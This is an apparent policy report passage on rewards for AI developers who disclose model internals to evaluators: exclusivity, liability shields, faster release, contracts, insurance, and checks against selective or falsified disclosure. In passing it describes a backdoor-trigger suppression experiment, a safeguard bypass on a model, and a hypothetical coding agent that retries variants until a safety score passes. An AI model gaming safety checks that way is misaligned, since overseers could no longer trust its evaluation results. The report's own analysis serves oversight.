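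Foreign developers can catch up before a 12-month right expires. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also called Z.AI) could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was only five months old, and Anthropic had considered it too dangerous for general release. The comparison covers only hacking, where Chinese models may be unusually close. But without general access to Mythos Preview, Zhipu probably could not have caught up just by distilling it, though it may have learned from other American models. A right against distilling Mythos Preview would therefore not have preserved much of Anthropic's lead.

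The largest American developers would be even less affected. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI can all train strong models without distilling each other's. A right to stop others from distilling a model or using its weights would mainly hold back smaller companies and foreign imitators. Each developer's closest competitors could still release something better, so exclusivity might preserve only a small share of an older model's earnings. In the earlier worked example, preserving a third was too little to persuade a developer with a 10% chance of a bad finding.

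The few leading developers could also gain too much. If each had the right to stop others from learning from its outputs, new companies would have fewer ways to enter the market. *Shadow Derivatives* describes how contracts already have this effect by keeping what a model learns inside the company that runs it. A statute would extend those limits to people who never signed a contract. The statute could reduce the problem by requiring developers to license their outputs at a fixed price, but this would also reduce the reward.

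### The cost to open research

Academic researchers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, because small models take less compute to study and modify. Evaluators may want to do the same, for instance to build a tool that recognizes a particular model's harmful answers. A broad right to block distillation could make both groups ask permission from the companies whose models they are examining.

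If the exclusive right also covered models descended from unlawful distillation, researchers who had never taken anything from an American developer might have to stop using popular open models. These could include Alibaba's Qwen models, which US agencies have accused the company of improving through distillation. One safety experiment transferred a control method from a small Qwen model to larger ones.

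Maldonado wants the House bill to include safe harbors for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing. Guan would similarly protect noncommercial research and accountability audits. These exceptions seem essential in a law meant to help evaluators. The hardest case is a university that distills a model for research and publishes the weights, since a competitor could download them the next day. Congress could let the university publish its findings immediately but delay releasing the weights until the exclusivity period ends.

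Looser rules on distillation have drawbacks too. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. That is a reason to offer developers some protection, but the exclusive right doesn't need to cover research.

### Borrowing from drug law

Several papers on AI cite drug companies as a model for balancing openness and profit, but they do not describe the exchange in the Hatch-Waxman Act accurately enough to build on. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi et al., 2025) proposes a disclosure rule for AI and cites the Act as a precedent. Within one to three months of releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to publish the weights of a small model trained on the same data and distilled from the large one. This "analog" would have 0.5% to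 5% as many parameters. Anyone could study it, while the developer kept the full model private.

The rule would be cheap to follow. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with eight billion parameters would cost $92,759, including three years of hosting, or about 0.1% of what they assume a frontier model costs.

The analog would be useful only if findings on it carried over to the full model. The paper's best evidence of this is its experiment on Qwen models. Researchers planted a hidden trigger for bad behavior in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then learned an adjustment to its activations that suppressed the behavior. When they transferred the adjustment to models with 1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters, it cut the trigger's success rate from about 100% to under 5%.

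This is promising, but those models were only three and six times larger than the one the researchers started with. Another experiment in the paper transferred similar adjustments to models up to eight times larger. A frontier model would be 20 to 200 times larger than its analog, so the proposal depends on the results holding across a much wider gap. An analog also can't show how dangerous the full model is, because it is designed to be less capable. It could help researchers develop safety methods, but evaluators would still need access to the full model.

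Upadhyay and colleagues wrongly describe the Hatch-Waxman Act as requiring companies to disclose chemical formulations and trial results so that others can make generics once patents expire. Section 104 of the Act requires the FDA, not companies, to release safety and effectiveness data, which it has mostly withheld, and doesn't cover formulations. Generic companies don't need the trial results because they can rely on the FDA's earlier finding that the drug is safe and effective. Patents are a better precedent for making a company describe its product to future competitors.

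Tomei and colleagues use the analogy more loosely. They present patents as a fair trade of temporary exclusivity for public knowledge, then praise drug companies for telling investors about trial methods, regulatory milestones and scientific uncertainties without revealing their formulations. Their account of formulations is the opposite of the analog proposal's, and closer to the truth. They recommend that AI developers likewise disclose their processes, such as how they classify and reduce risks, but keep the technical details private.

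This may be enough for investors, but it leaves out the regulator. Investors can accept a short announcement about a drug trial partly because the company must give the FDA the full results before it can sell the drug. A developer that published only its processes would give evaluators promises they couldn't check. The passage in Tomei and colleagues' paper also doesn't mention data exclusivity, so it doesn't help decide how long AI developers should have protection or what they should have to show to earn it.

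## Offering liability protection, faster release or government contracts

Exclusivity does little for a developer whose closest rivals can build a better model without copying it. Other rewards don't depend on holding rivals back. A government could protect a cooperative developer from certain lawsuits, let it release models sooner or buy its products, and an insurer could charge it lower premiums. US lawmakers have worked mostly on protection from lawsuits, and what they have enacted is much weaker than what supporters first proposed.

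### Protection from lawsuits

People harmed with the help of an AI model may be able to sue its developer in tort, the branch of law that covers injuries and damaged property. Dean Ball thinks developers almost certainly face such liability for some harms already, but nobody knows how far it extends. A developer might therefore show evaluators much of its model's internals in return for certainty about its liability.

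*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes the fullest version of this trade. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from liability only when professionals use their models. California and Connecticut considered ideas close to Ball's but settled for less extensive measures.

| Arrangement | What the developer shows | What it gains | Who decides | How it can lose the benefit |
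|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Whatever a licensed private body asks for in a yearly audit | Immunity from tort claims over customers' misuse | The private body | Breaking the standards; reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct |
| RISE Act (introduced June 2025) | Documents about the model, mostly to the public | Immunity for errors when licensed professionals use the model | A court, if someone sues | Recklessness; willful misconduct; harm that results from out-of-date documents |
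| California's SB 813 as introduced (March 2025) | Known risks, incidents and safety measures, to a private certifier | A full defense against claims for injury or property damage | The certifier | Intentional misconduct; losing the certificate before the injury |
| SB 813 as enacted (September 2026) | Whatever it agrees on with an auditor | A court may take the audit into account | A court | The court may give the audit little weight |
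| Connecticut pilot (from October 2027) | Whatever a state-approved verifier requires | It can present its verification in some private lawsuits | The verifier | Recklessness; misleading the verifier; ignoring required fixes |

Under Ball's plan, a government commission licenses private bodies, which write safety standards and certify developers that choose to join. Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to empty people's bank accounts. The victims could sue the criminal, but could sue the developer only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the model escaped from the developer's own tests and emptied the accounts itself, the developer would have no special protection.

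The commission could also revoke a private body's license, which would strip protection from every developer that body had certified. Ball intends this threat to keep developers from choosing the most lenient certifier. But revocation would punish careful developers for another company's failure, so a commission might hesitate to use it.

Ball lets the private bodies decide what to inspect. One might demand access to weights and training logs while another accepted written policies, and clients of both would get the same immunity. Since these bodies would compete partly on cost, the commission would probably need to set a minimum level of access.

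The idea grew out of "regulatory markets," which the law professor Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark first proposed in 2019. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a system in which government sets the results it wants, such as a low rate of accidents, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies must buy oversight from one of these regulators but can choose which. A private regulator of banks, for example, might require automated sampling of a bank's transactions and its AI systems' performance, which would be deeper and more continuous than a yearly audit. Ball adapted this system into a voluntary exchange, whereas Hadfield and Clark would make oversight mandatory.

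### Documents for the public

The RISE Act (U.S. Congress, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*) has the most precise disclosure terms. For example, if a doctor relied on a model's mistaken advice and harmed a patient, the patient could still sue the doctor, but could not sue the developer if it had published two documents before release and given professionals clear guidance on the model's limits.

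One document, a model card, describes the sources of the training data, the tests and their results, and the safeguards. The other, a model specification, contains the instructions that shape the model's behavior, including hidden prompts, any "constitution" that guided training, and the scoring rules for people who rate the model's answers. Developers often keep such material private, and it could help an outsider work out whether training rewarded the wrong thing.

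A developer could black out parts of the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. Developers would therefore have much less room to hide bad news than drug makers have under the FDA's reading of section 104. The standard for the model card is weaker. The card must be at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers," so if every developer published little, all would still qualify.

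Under Senator Cynthia Lummis' bill, no agency would check a developer's documents in advance. The developer would have 30 days to update them after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new flaw. Missing that deadline would end its immunity only if the delay led to harm. In her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), Lummis denies that the bill gives AI "blanket immunity." That is fair, but the bill covers mistakes in professional work, while evaluators worry most about weapons, hacking and loss of control. It would reward developers for publishing useful documents, but would not give anyone access to a model's weights or activations.

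### How California's shield disappeared

The first version of SB 813 would have protected developers even more than Ball's plan, because only intentional misconduct would have defeated the defense. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certifiers would have had to plan how developers would disclose detected risks, incident reports and efforts to reduce risk. The defense would have depended on whether the model had a certificate when the injury occurred, so revoking the certificate later would not have helped people already hurt.

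The California Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents lawyers who sue them, both opposed the bill. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records that by May 2025 a rebuttable presumption had replaced the full defense. A court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

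The bill then became mainly a plan for setting audit standards. The version in California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) relied on a new state commission and independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies licensed to certify that AI developers meet safety standards. Technology trade associations still opposed it. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the Chamber's complaint that seven commissioners could not have enough expertise to judge AI in fields as different as health care and transportation. The final bill dropped the commission and gave its work to an existing agency.

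The governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, without the proposed liability shield, although LawAI's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* says the whole bill failed. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the agency until January 1, 2028, to decide who can become an independent verification organization (IVO). No developer has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a qualifying audit of that system is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

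This is a small reward, because a developer could probably have offered a good audit as evidence that it took care even without the Act. The Act also doesn't prevent an injured person from using the auditor's findings against the developer, so a developer with doubts about its model has a reason to avoid the audit.

### Connecticut's test

Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot program in spring 2026 that gives certification slightly more legal value. The state may approve up to five IVOs. Each IVO proposes which harms it will guard against, what level of risk is acceptable and how it will measure that risk. A developer can then show its verification to a court when a private party sues over an injury or property damage, but only if the harm is one the IVO checked for.

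The rules described in a Connecticut General Assembly bill analysis (2026) make the benefit depend on honest disclosure. A developer can't use the verification in court if it materially misleads its IVO or ignores a correction the IVO ordered. IVOs must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change, including a change to its training data. This would make it harder for a developer to get a safe model certified and then sell a different one.

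A developer also takes on some risk by joining. IVOs must share data with the state attorney general, and a developer can't use its verification as a defense if the attorney general sues. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813 and supports the pilot, expects companies to join anyway for the help in private lawsuits and a "trusted seal of approval."

The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it begins. Courts may not have ruled on any certificates by then, so although the evaluation will show how many companies joined, it may not show how they benefited.

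Neither state's law guarantees an IVO access to weights, activations or training data. An IVO could insist on access, but the developer could choose a less demanding IVO instead. Explicit rights of access are more common in laws that require audits, such as the Illinois law, which entitles auditors to all reasonably necessary materials.

### Whether immunity makes developers careless

The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected to the original full shield on the grounds that people who can't be sued have less reason to take care. Immunity also makes injured people bear losses that somebody else caused. The objection applies equally to Ball's shield.

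Ball replies that courts are a poor way to set safety standards for a technology this general. Most tort cases end in settlement or dismissal, so they produce few precedents. Those that reach trial depend on the facts that happen to come up and on juries with no technical training. Lawsuits also tend to target whoever has the most money. Ball points out that people defrauded over the telephone can't sue the phone company, and argues that a model able to help with almost any task should get similar treatment. An audit before release might also prevent harm that a lawsuit could only compensate for.

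The comparison with phone companies is incomplete because an AI model, unlike a phone line, can explain to the user how to commit the fraud. By Ball's figures, about half the money from tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal program for people injured by vaccines. But that program pays victims from a fund, while Ball's shield would leave many victims of AI misuse able to collect only from the person who misused the model. A shield for AI developers would be easier to defend if they paid into a similar fund.

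Immunity also appeals to different developers than exclusivity does. In the earlier example, the expected cost of disclosure was $40 million plus $1 billion times the chance of a bad finding. Suppose a developer's expected losses from misuse lawsuits are $1.2 billion times that same chance, and immunity would remove them all. With a 10% chance of a bad finding, disclosure would cost the developer $140 million and save it $120 million in lawsuits, so it would refuse. With a 50% chance, disclosure would cost $540 million and save $600 million, so it would accept.

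With these invented figures, the shield attracts only developers whose chance of a bad finding is above 20%, whereas six months of exclusivity attracted only those below 26%. This helps evaluators, who most need to see the riskier models. It also strengthens the committee's objection, because the developers that gain most from immunity are those most likely to cause harm. The result then depends on whether certifiers make developers fix what they find. If they don't, the shield would reward developers of dangerous models without making those models safer.

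Ball suggests milder versions in which the shield would cover only incidents below a set size, such as $500 million in property damage. For larger incidents, developers could face full liability or receive a presumption of reasonable care. Keeping full liability for the largest disasters would preserve developers' reason to prevent them. Ball expects some developers would stay out of the scheme if it offered only a presumption for all claims.

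### A review before release

Releasing a model sooner can be very valuable to a developer; in the earlier example, a two-week head start was worth about $250 million. A priority review voucher can get a drug to market sooner because every new drug already has to wait for FDA review. No US law makes AI developers wait before releasing a model, so the government has no routine delay to shorten.

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), sets up a less formal arrangement. The National Security Agency uses a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models." Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier plan asked for 90 days, according to R&D World (2026). Lennett (2026),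 in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

Trusted partners are organizations that get early access to a powerful model, usually to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Anthropic had already run such a program with about 50 partners for its Mythos model, and Mozilla used the model to fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser. Under the order, the government helps developers choose these partners.

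The order doesn't call for weights, training data or unpublished test results, and doesn't specify what level of access the government should have. It provides for protecting the developer's confidential information and intellectual property, but not for publishing the findings. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol that June, OpenAI supplied the model's raw reasoning and a version without safeguards, neither of which the order mentions.

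The order's text offers developers very little in return. It rules out using the section on model review to create a mandatory licensing system, but it doesn't promise a quicker decision or protection from lawsuits, and it states that it gives nobody a legally enforceable benefit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kicking the Tires* (2026), which had proposed voluntary testing a month earlier, expected developers to join to avoid a public backlash and perhaps stricter formal rules.

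### What happened to Fable and GPT-5.6

Cooperation gave Anthropic little protection. The company says it had tested Fable with government officials and received assurances that the model was safe. Then Amazon reported a way around the model's safeguards. The government responded with export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos, even inside the United States. Anthropic found the ban so hard to enforce that it shut the models down.

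Fable returned after several weeks of private negotiations. It had new restrictions and switched more often to weaker models. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* quotes a source who thought an agreed scale for the severity of such safeguard failures might have prevented the export controls.

OpenAI's release went more smoothly. The company delayed GPT-5.6, reportedly at the White House's request, and released it widely in July after talks with the government. Chief executive Sam Altman called the process "very productive." The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

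*The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise." Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, and doesn't want an FDA for AI. But the FDA at least has an established process and must give technical reasons. AI developers don't know what would make a model too dangerous to release or safe enough, and they have no clear way to appeal.

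This criticism seems right about the summer's events, but both disputes came before August 1, when the voluntary framework was due, so they are weaker evidence of how the finished system works. There is also good reason to keep the test classified, since publishing it could help attackers or let developers train for it. The government could still publish the consequences of each result and a deadline for its decision.

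If its account is correct, Anthropic showed the government its model and was shut down anyway. A developer in that position might still cooperate out of fear, but it would have little reason to volunteer an alarming finding that officials had missed. For early release to work as a reward, the government would have to bind itself to allow a model's release once the developer had met stated terms, unless important new evidence emerged.

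Officials also need enough staff to deliver what they promise developers. Axios cites an estimate that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation needs $84 million a year for the work the administration has assigned it, and reports that it has $15 million. The median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases was 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023, according to one count in R&D World. A 30-day review takes up more than half of that gap. If the review delayed sales, it would cost the developer in the earlier example about $500 million, although a developer could probably run much of the review while finishing the model.

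### Government contracts

A government can also ask for disclosure as a customer. An agency could require a moderate-assurance audit (AAL-2) before buying a model, pay only after the auditor confirmed access, and decline to renew the contract if the developer stopped cooperating. A contract gives the government leverage for as long as the developer wants the business, whereas the government can't take back an early release.

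The June order comes close to such an arrangement. It directs officials to help federal agencies, state and local authorities, and operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. That could bring developers new customers, but the order doesn't reserve the business for developers that take part in the review. The government could add that condition at little cost.

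American officials already use purchasing rules to keep some models out of government. The Commerce Department and the Navy have blocked the Chinese model DeepSeek from government devices, and a bipartisan bill would bar models tied to foreign adversaries from all federal agencies. A disclosure condition would select models by what their developers had shown evaluators about the models' internals, rather than by origin.

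The profit on a government contract would have to exceed the expected cost of disclosure, which was $140 million for the developer with a 10% chance of a bad finding. A developer that earns most of its money from companies and consumers might decline the contract. Officials can also use the government's purchasing power to punish companies they dislike. Londoño warns that the administration could retaliate against an AI developer with a supply-chain risk designation, which can shut a company out of government business. Published contract terms that applied to every bidder would reduce that danger.

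### Insurers, investors and large customers

In the interview with Kahn, Brundage suggests that large businesses could insist on audits before buying AI models, to make sure the models work as promised and carry no hidden risks. Insurers and investors could also push for audits. The AI Underwriting Company helps fund Brundage's nonprofit, so at least one company in the insurance business sees some value in audits.

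An insurer has a direct reason to inspect a developer, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk. It may also care about harm that the developer would otherwise ignore. LawAI gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors, but the owner gets only part of that benefit. An insurer that covers the whole neighborhood gets much more of it, so it has more reason to pay for the work.

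AI insurance is far from working this way. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers can't see which models their clients run, what they use them for or whether the promised controls exist, so they can't tell careful clients from careless ones or notice when a client takes more risks after buying cover. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify clients' security.

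A lower premium is also unlikely to pay for deep disclosure by itself. Suppose an insurer covers $1 billion in claims and estimates a 3% chance of having to pay them all. It must charge at least $30 million. If an audit lowers that estimate to 1%, it could charge $10 million. The $20 million saving would easily cover an AAL-2 audit, which costs about $1 million. But in the earlier example, disclosure cost even a developer certain of a clean result $40 million, mostly because of the risk of a leak.

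Insurers would have more influence if developers couldn't operate without cover. LawAI proposes making liability insurance mandatory, so that the people judging a developer's safety have their own money at stake. It prefers this to letting developers choose and pay their certifiers.

Liability shields and insurance work against each other. A developer with immunity from misuse claims doesn't need insurance against them, and an insurer that will never pay such claims has no reason to investigate the risk. Lawmakers who wanted insurers to demand access to model internals would therefore have to leave developers with substantial liability.

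### What each reward could buy

The value of these rewards depends heavily on how courts and customers behave, so the comparison below is a judgment rather than a measurement.

| Reward | Value to the developer | Cost to the public | Deepest disclosure it could plausibly buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad shield against misuse claims | Potentially very large, especially for risky models | Victims go uncompensated; developers may take less care | White-box access for a certifier, if the law demands it |
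| Certification as evidence in court | Small until courts show how much it counts | Low, unless weak certificates mislead judges | Internal documents and limited testing |
| Immunity for professional errors | Moderate for developers that sell to doctors and lawyers | Some injured clients can recover less | Public documents about training and tests |
| Faster release | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a few weeks | Less time to find dangers | A pre-release model and internal test reports, for the government |
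| Government contract | The profit on the contract | Agencies may have to pass over a better or cheaper model | An AAL-2 audit for the agency, with a public summary |
| Lower insurance premium | Probably tens of millions of dollars | Very low | Evidence about safeguards and past incidents, for the insurer |

Government contracts are probably the easiest incentive to start with. The government can specify the access it wants, the public doesn't give up any right to sue, and if the arrangement fails, it ends when the contract does. However, contracts would reach only developers that want the government's business.

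A liability shield could persuade more developers to disclose, including some with worrying models. To justify its cost to victims, the shield would have to require white-box access and leave developers liable for the largest disasters. California and Connecticut have so far avoided that cost by offering developers very little, and they will probably get little disclosure in return.

Faster release may be worth the most to developers, but the government can offer it reliably only if releases are normally delayed. Congress would first have to require a review before release, then shorten it for developers that disclosed more about their models' internals to evaluators.

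## Checking that the disclosure is complete and honest

When a reward depends on disclosure, a developer can profit from a disclosure that only looks complete. If a government allows earlier release to developers that show evaluators their models and records, a developer that shows only a favorable selection gets the same head start as one that shows everything, unless someone can detect the omissions.

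### Four ways to fall short

The developer can supply the wrong version of the model. An evaluator might test a cautious version in March, and customers might get a version in April that further training has made more compliant. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even tests on the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An agreement therefore has to name the versions it covers, including those the developer uses only in-house.

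The developer can also choose which results to report. If it runs ten tests and reports only the six that went well, every number in the report is true, but the report is incomplete.

Training records can be incomplete. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether a developer trained on the dataset it disclosed from whether it also trained on anything else. Statistical tests can help with the first question, because a model usually predicts text from its training data better than other text. The second is much harder to answer, because an evaluator has to know what to look for.

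Finally, the developer can test several versions of a model and submit one that passes. Suppose the developer has 20 versions, each of which answers 5% of prompts dangerously, and a version passes if it gives at most two dangerous answers to 100 prompts. Each version has about a 12% chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, there is about a 92% chance that at least one passes. The developer can submit a passing version with accurate records.

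### Adversarial multiplicity

*Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) measures how far a company can go by choosing or adjusting models to suit itself. It mostly studies fairly simple models that predict yes-or-no outcomes from tables of data, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. Many such models are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people, so a company that wants a certain answer can look for an accurate model that gives it.

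They treat a model as good enough if:

**L ≤ (1 + ε) × L\***

L is the model's error on data held back from training, L\* is the error of the best ordinary model, and ε is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 1% and a best error of 0.200, any model with an error up to 0.202 qualifies.

Chou and colleagues use the term "hard manipulation" for cases where the company edits the model's internal numbers directly. For example, a model might score three loan applicants as a + b, b + c and a + c, where a, b and c are adjustable numbers. Raising a and b by 0.5 each and lowering c by 0.5 raises the first applicant's score by 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. Chou and colleagues prove that a company can change any one person's score without changing the others if the model is flexible enough, which roughly means it has at least as many adjustable numbers as people to score. The exception is that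 if the model can't tell two people apart, their scores must change together.

They tried this on four public datasets and could reverse the decision for every person they checked except one, while keeping the error within 1% of the original. Changing one person's result barely affects the error, which is an average over thousands of people.

In soft manipulation, the company trains many reasonable models with different settings and keeps the one it likes, without editing anything. Chou and colleagues trained about 2,400 to 2,800 models per dataset and counted the people for whom at least one good-enough model reversed the decision. They repeated the count with extra checks on how well each model ranked people, how realistic its probabilities were and how evenly it treated different groups.

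| What the models predict | Decisions reversible with one accuracy check | Decisions reversible with the extra checks |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment of home-equity loans | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Rearrest within two years | 38.4% | 22.9% |
| Income above $50,000 | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Credit risk at a German bank | 48.5% | 35.0% |

Overall estimates can change as well. The best ordinary model attributed 32% of the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California to climate change. By choosing among equally accurate models, Chou and colleagues could get anything from −11% to 48%. The extra checks ruled out the negative figures, which are physically implausible, but still allowed an estimate of 1%. A company that a court might hold liable for climate damage would prefer 1% to 32%.

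What an evaluator can catch depends on what the company has to show:

| What the evaluator receives | Edited model | Selected model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| The above, plus the chance to query the model | Missed | Missed |
| The above, plus training data and code | Caught | Missed |
| The above, plus a search plan registered in advance | Caught | Caught |

The table assumes that companies avoid outright lies, which carry penalties, but are willing to give vague descriptions of what they did. Training data and code don't reveal that a company picked its model from several it had trained, because retraining from them produces the same model. The evaluator also needs to know which other models the company trained and how it had planned to choose among them. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, and found no setting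 in which the rules required companies to register such a plan.

They warn that language models may behave differently. Developers save many versions of a model during training and can cheaply fine-tune more, so they could look for a convenient one without training 2,000 frontier models from scratch, which no developer could afford. The manipulation could also be unintentional. For example, an AI coding agent told to improve a safety score might keep trying variants until one passed.

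### True records that don't answer the question

A disclosure can also be accurate and still of little use. Shen and colleagues find three gaps in the rules on training data.

The specification gap is the difference between what a rule is for and what it makes developers disclose. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. An evaluator who wants to know whether that data includes a test's questions needs to search it for them. A summary listing books and websites can't show whether the questions are there, and no current policy requires developers to allow such searches.

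A disclosure rule can require more than anyone verifies, and food labels are a discouraging precedent. In 1994, the FDA found through random sampling that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet both federal agencies responsible for food labels later gave up random sampling. AB 2013 doesn't assign enforcement to any agency, and the likely penalties are at most $2,500 per violation. An honest summary can also help copyright holders sue, so a developer may reasonably decide that breaking the rule is cheaper than complying.

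The third gap is that disclosure may not change what developers do. Even a perfect account of the training data may reveal little about the finished model, because a developer can correct for bad data during training or build a biased model from good data. An agreement should therefore specify what the developer has to show and what happens after a bad finding, such as a fix before release.

### Tying the evidence to the released model

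Registration, fingerprints and spot checks could close most of these loopholes. Combined, they might work as follows.

1. Before testing, the developer lists the versions it has trained and states how it will choose the one to submit.
2. The evaluator registers the main tests, the number of attempts, the passing score and the treatment of cheating. It can register a hash of the questions, so that it can later prove it didn't change them without revealing them now.
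3. The developer computes a hash of the submitted weights, along with separate hashes of the hidden instructions and safety filters. The evaluator records all of them with the date.
4. The evaluator runs the registered tests and reports every result, including failed and abandoned attempts.
5. At release, the evaluator compares the recorded hashes with those of the files that customers' requests actually reach. The servers themselves have to produce the new hashes, for instance through a secure enclave, because a dishonest developer could simply send the old ones again.
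6. The government grants the reward. The evaluator continues to make unannounced checks, and the developer loses the reward if they reveal a material falsehood.

The second step would have fixed in advance how to count cheating, a choice that greatly affected METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. But registered tests can miss behavior nobody expected, so evaluators also need freedom to run unplanned tests, which they can report separately.

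Even a harmless update, such as one that makes the model cheaper to run, would change the hash. The agreement would have to specify which changes need only a notice and which need new tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Chou and colleagues propose that companies keep dated versions of their models, so that disputes are judged against the model in use at the time.

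Spot checks work well for detecting false records. If a developer has altered 5% of its training logs, an evaluator who inspects 50 logs at random has about a 92% chance of finding at least one altered log. Retesting on new prompts also works well for catching models that passed by chance. The version that did so in the earlier example would have only a 12% chance of passing again on 100 new prompts.

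Neither check finds a training run that the developer left off the list, so the evaluator also has to search the computing records for processor time that matches no declared run. Cryptographic proofs of training can show that a certain training process could have produced the model, but they don't fully solve the problem because the developer supplies the data and may have engineered it.

### When honesty pays

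A developer that cares only about money will be honest if:

**p × F > G**

The chance that someone detects the concealment is p. F is everything the developer then loses, and G is what it gains by concealing.

In the earlier worked example, a bad finding delayed release by two months and cost the developer $1 billion, while the reward was exclusivity worth $300 million whatever the result. Hiding the finding saves the developer $1 billion, assuming any discovery comes too late to delay the release. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed $4 billion to deter this. If the developer only lost the reward, the expected penalty would be just $75 million.

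Existing fines wouldn't make up the difference. Shen and colleagues put the maximum for breaking the EU AI Act's transparency rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a developer with sales of $6 billion a year, 3% is $180 million. Adding the lost reward brings the developer's total loss to $480 million, so concealment would be profitable even if detection were certain.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if honesty costs two months' delay | Penalty needed if it costs one month |
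|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 25% | $4 billion | $2 billion |
| 50% | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 80% | $1.25 billion | $625 million |

Very large penalties also worry honest developers. If there is a 1% chance that an evaluator wrongly accuses the company, a $4 billion penalty has an expected cost of $40 million, which might keep some developers from accepting the bargain. Better detection and a quicker way to deal with bad findings both allow a smaller penalty. Paying only for clean results would increase the incentive to hide bad findings, because a developer that hid one would also gain the $300 million reward.

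### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

All of this assumes that the evaluator wants to find problems. LawAI objects that, under the leading proposals for private certification, developers would typically select and pay their own certifiers. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient one.

Refusing payment reduces an evaluator's incentive to please the developer but doesn't remove it. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI and has editorial control over its report. But it hopes to return in early 2027 for a broader assessment, and the two haven't yet agreed on terms, so it has a reason to maintain a good relationship with the company. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four partners, is in a more awkward position. Mowshowitz cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's findings are mainly for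 OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties and that people moving between developers and evaluators observe a cooling-off period. They also want standard contract terms that stop developers from shopping for a favorable auditor. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors," with government-approved standards, could revoke the accreditation of careless auditors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols, so the company accepts at least some of these recommendations. A government that pays for disclosure could go further by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a fund that all developers contribute to.

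The terms of an evaluator's contract matter as much as its fee. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may also explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to describe the limits of its work essential to the pilot. The agreements still let OpenAI help decide what evaluators examine. METR can set its own priorities in its first assessment, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment instead, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

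LawAI's alternative, mandatory liability insurance, puts the insurer's money at stake, but only for the losses it covers. If a policy pays up to $1 billion and a disaster would cost $50 billion, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $49 billion. It may also charge a high premium instead of inspecting anything, especially for rare disasters with no claims history. And it has little reason to publish what it learns, since a rival insurer could use it.

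Insurers may also refuse to cover AI risks at all. Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have asked governments for permission to exclude these risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide these requests quickly. An insurance mandate would need to limit such exclusions and require insurers to share serious findings with the government. Even then, it would be better suited to frequent, moderate losses than to the catastrophes that evaluators worry about most.

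### Letting staff talk to evaluators

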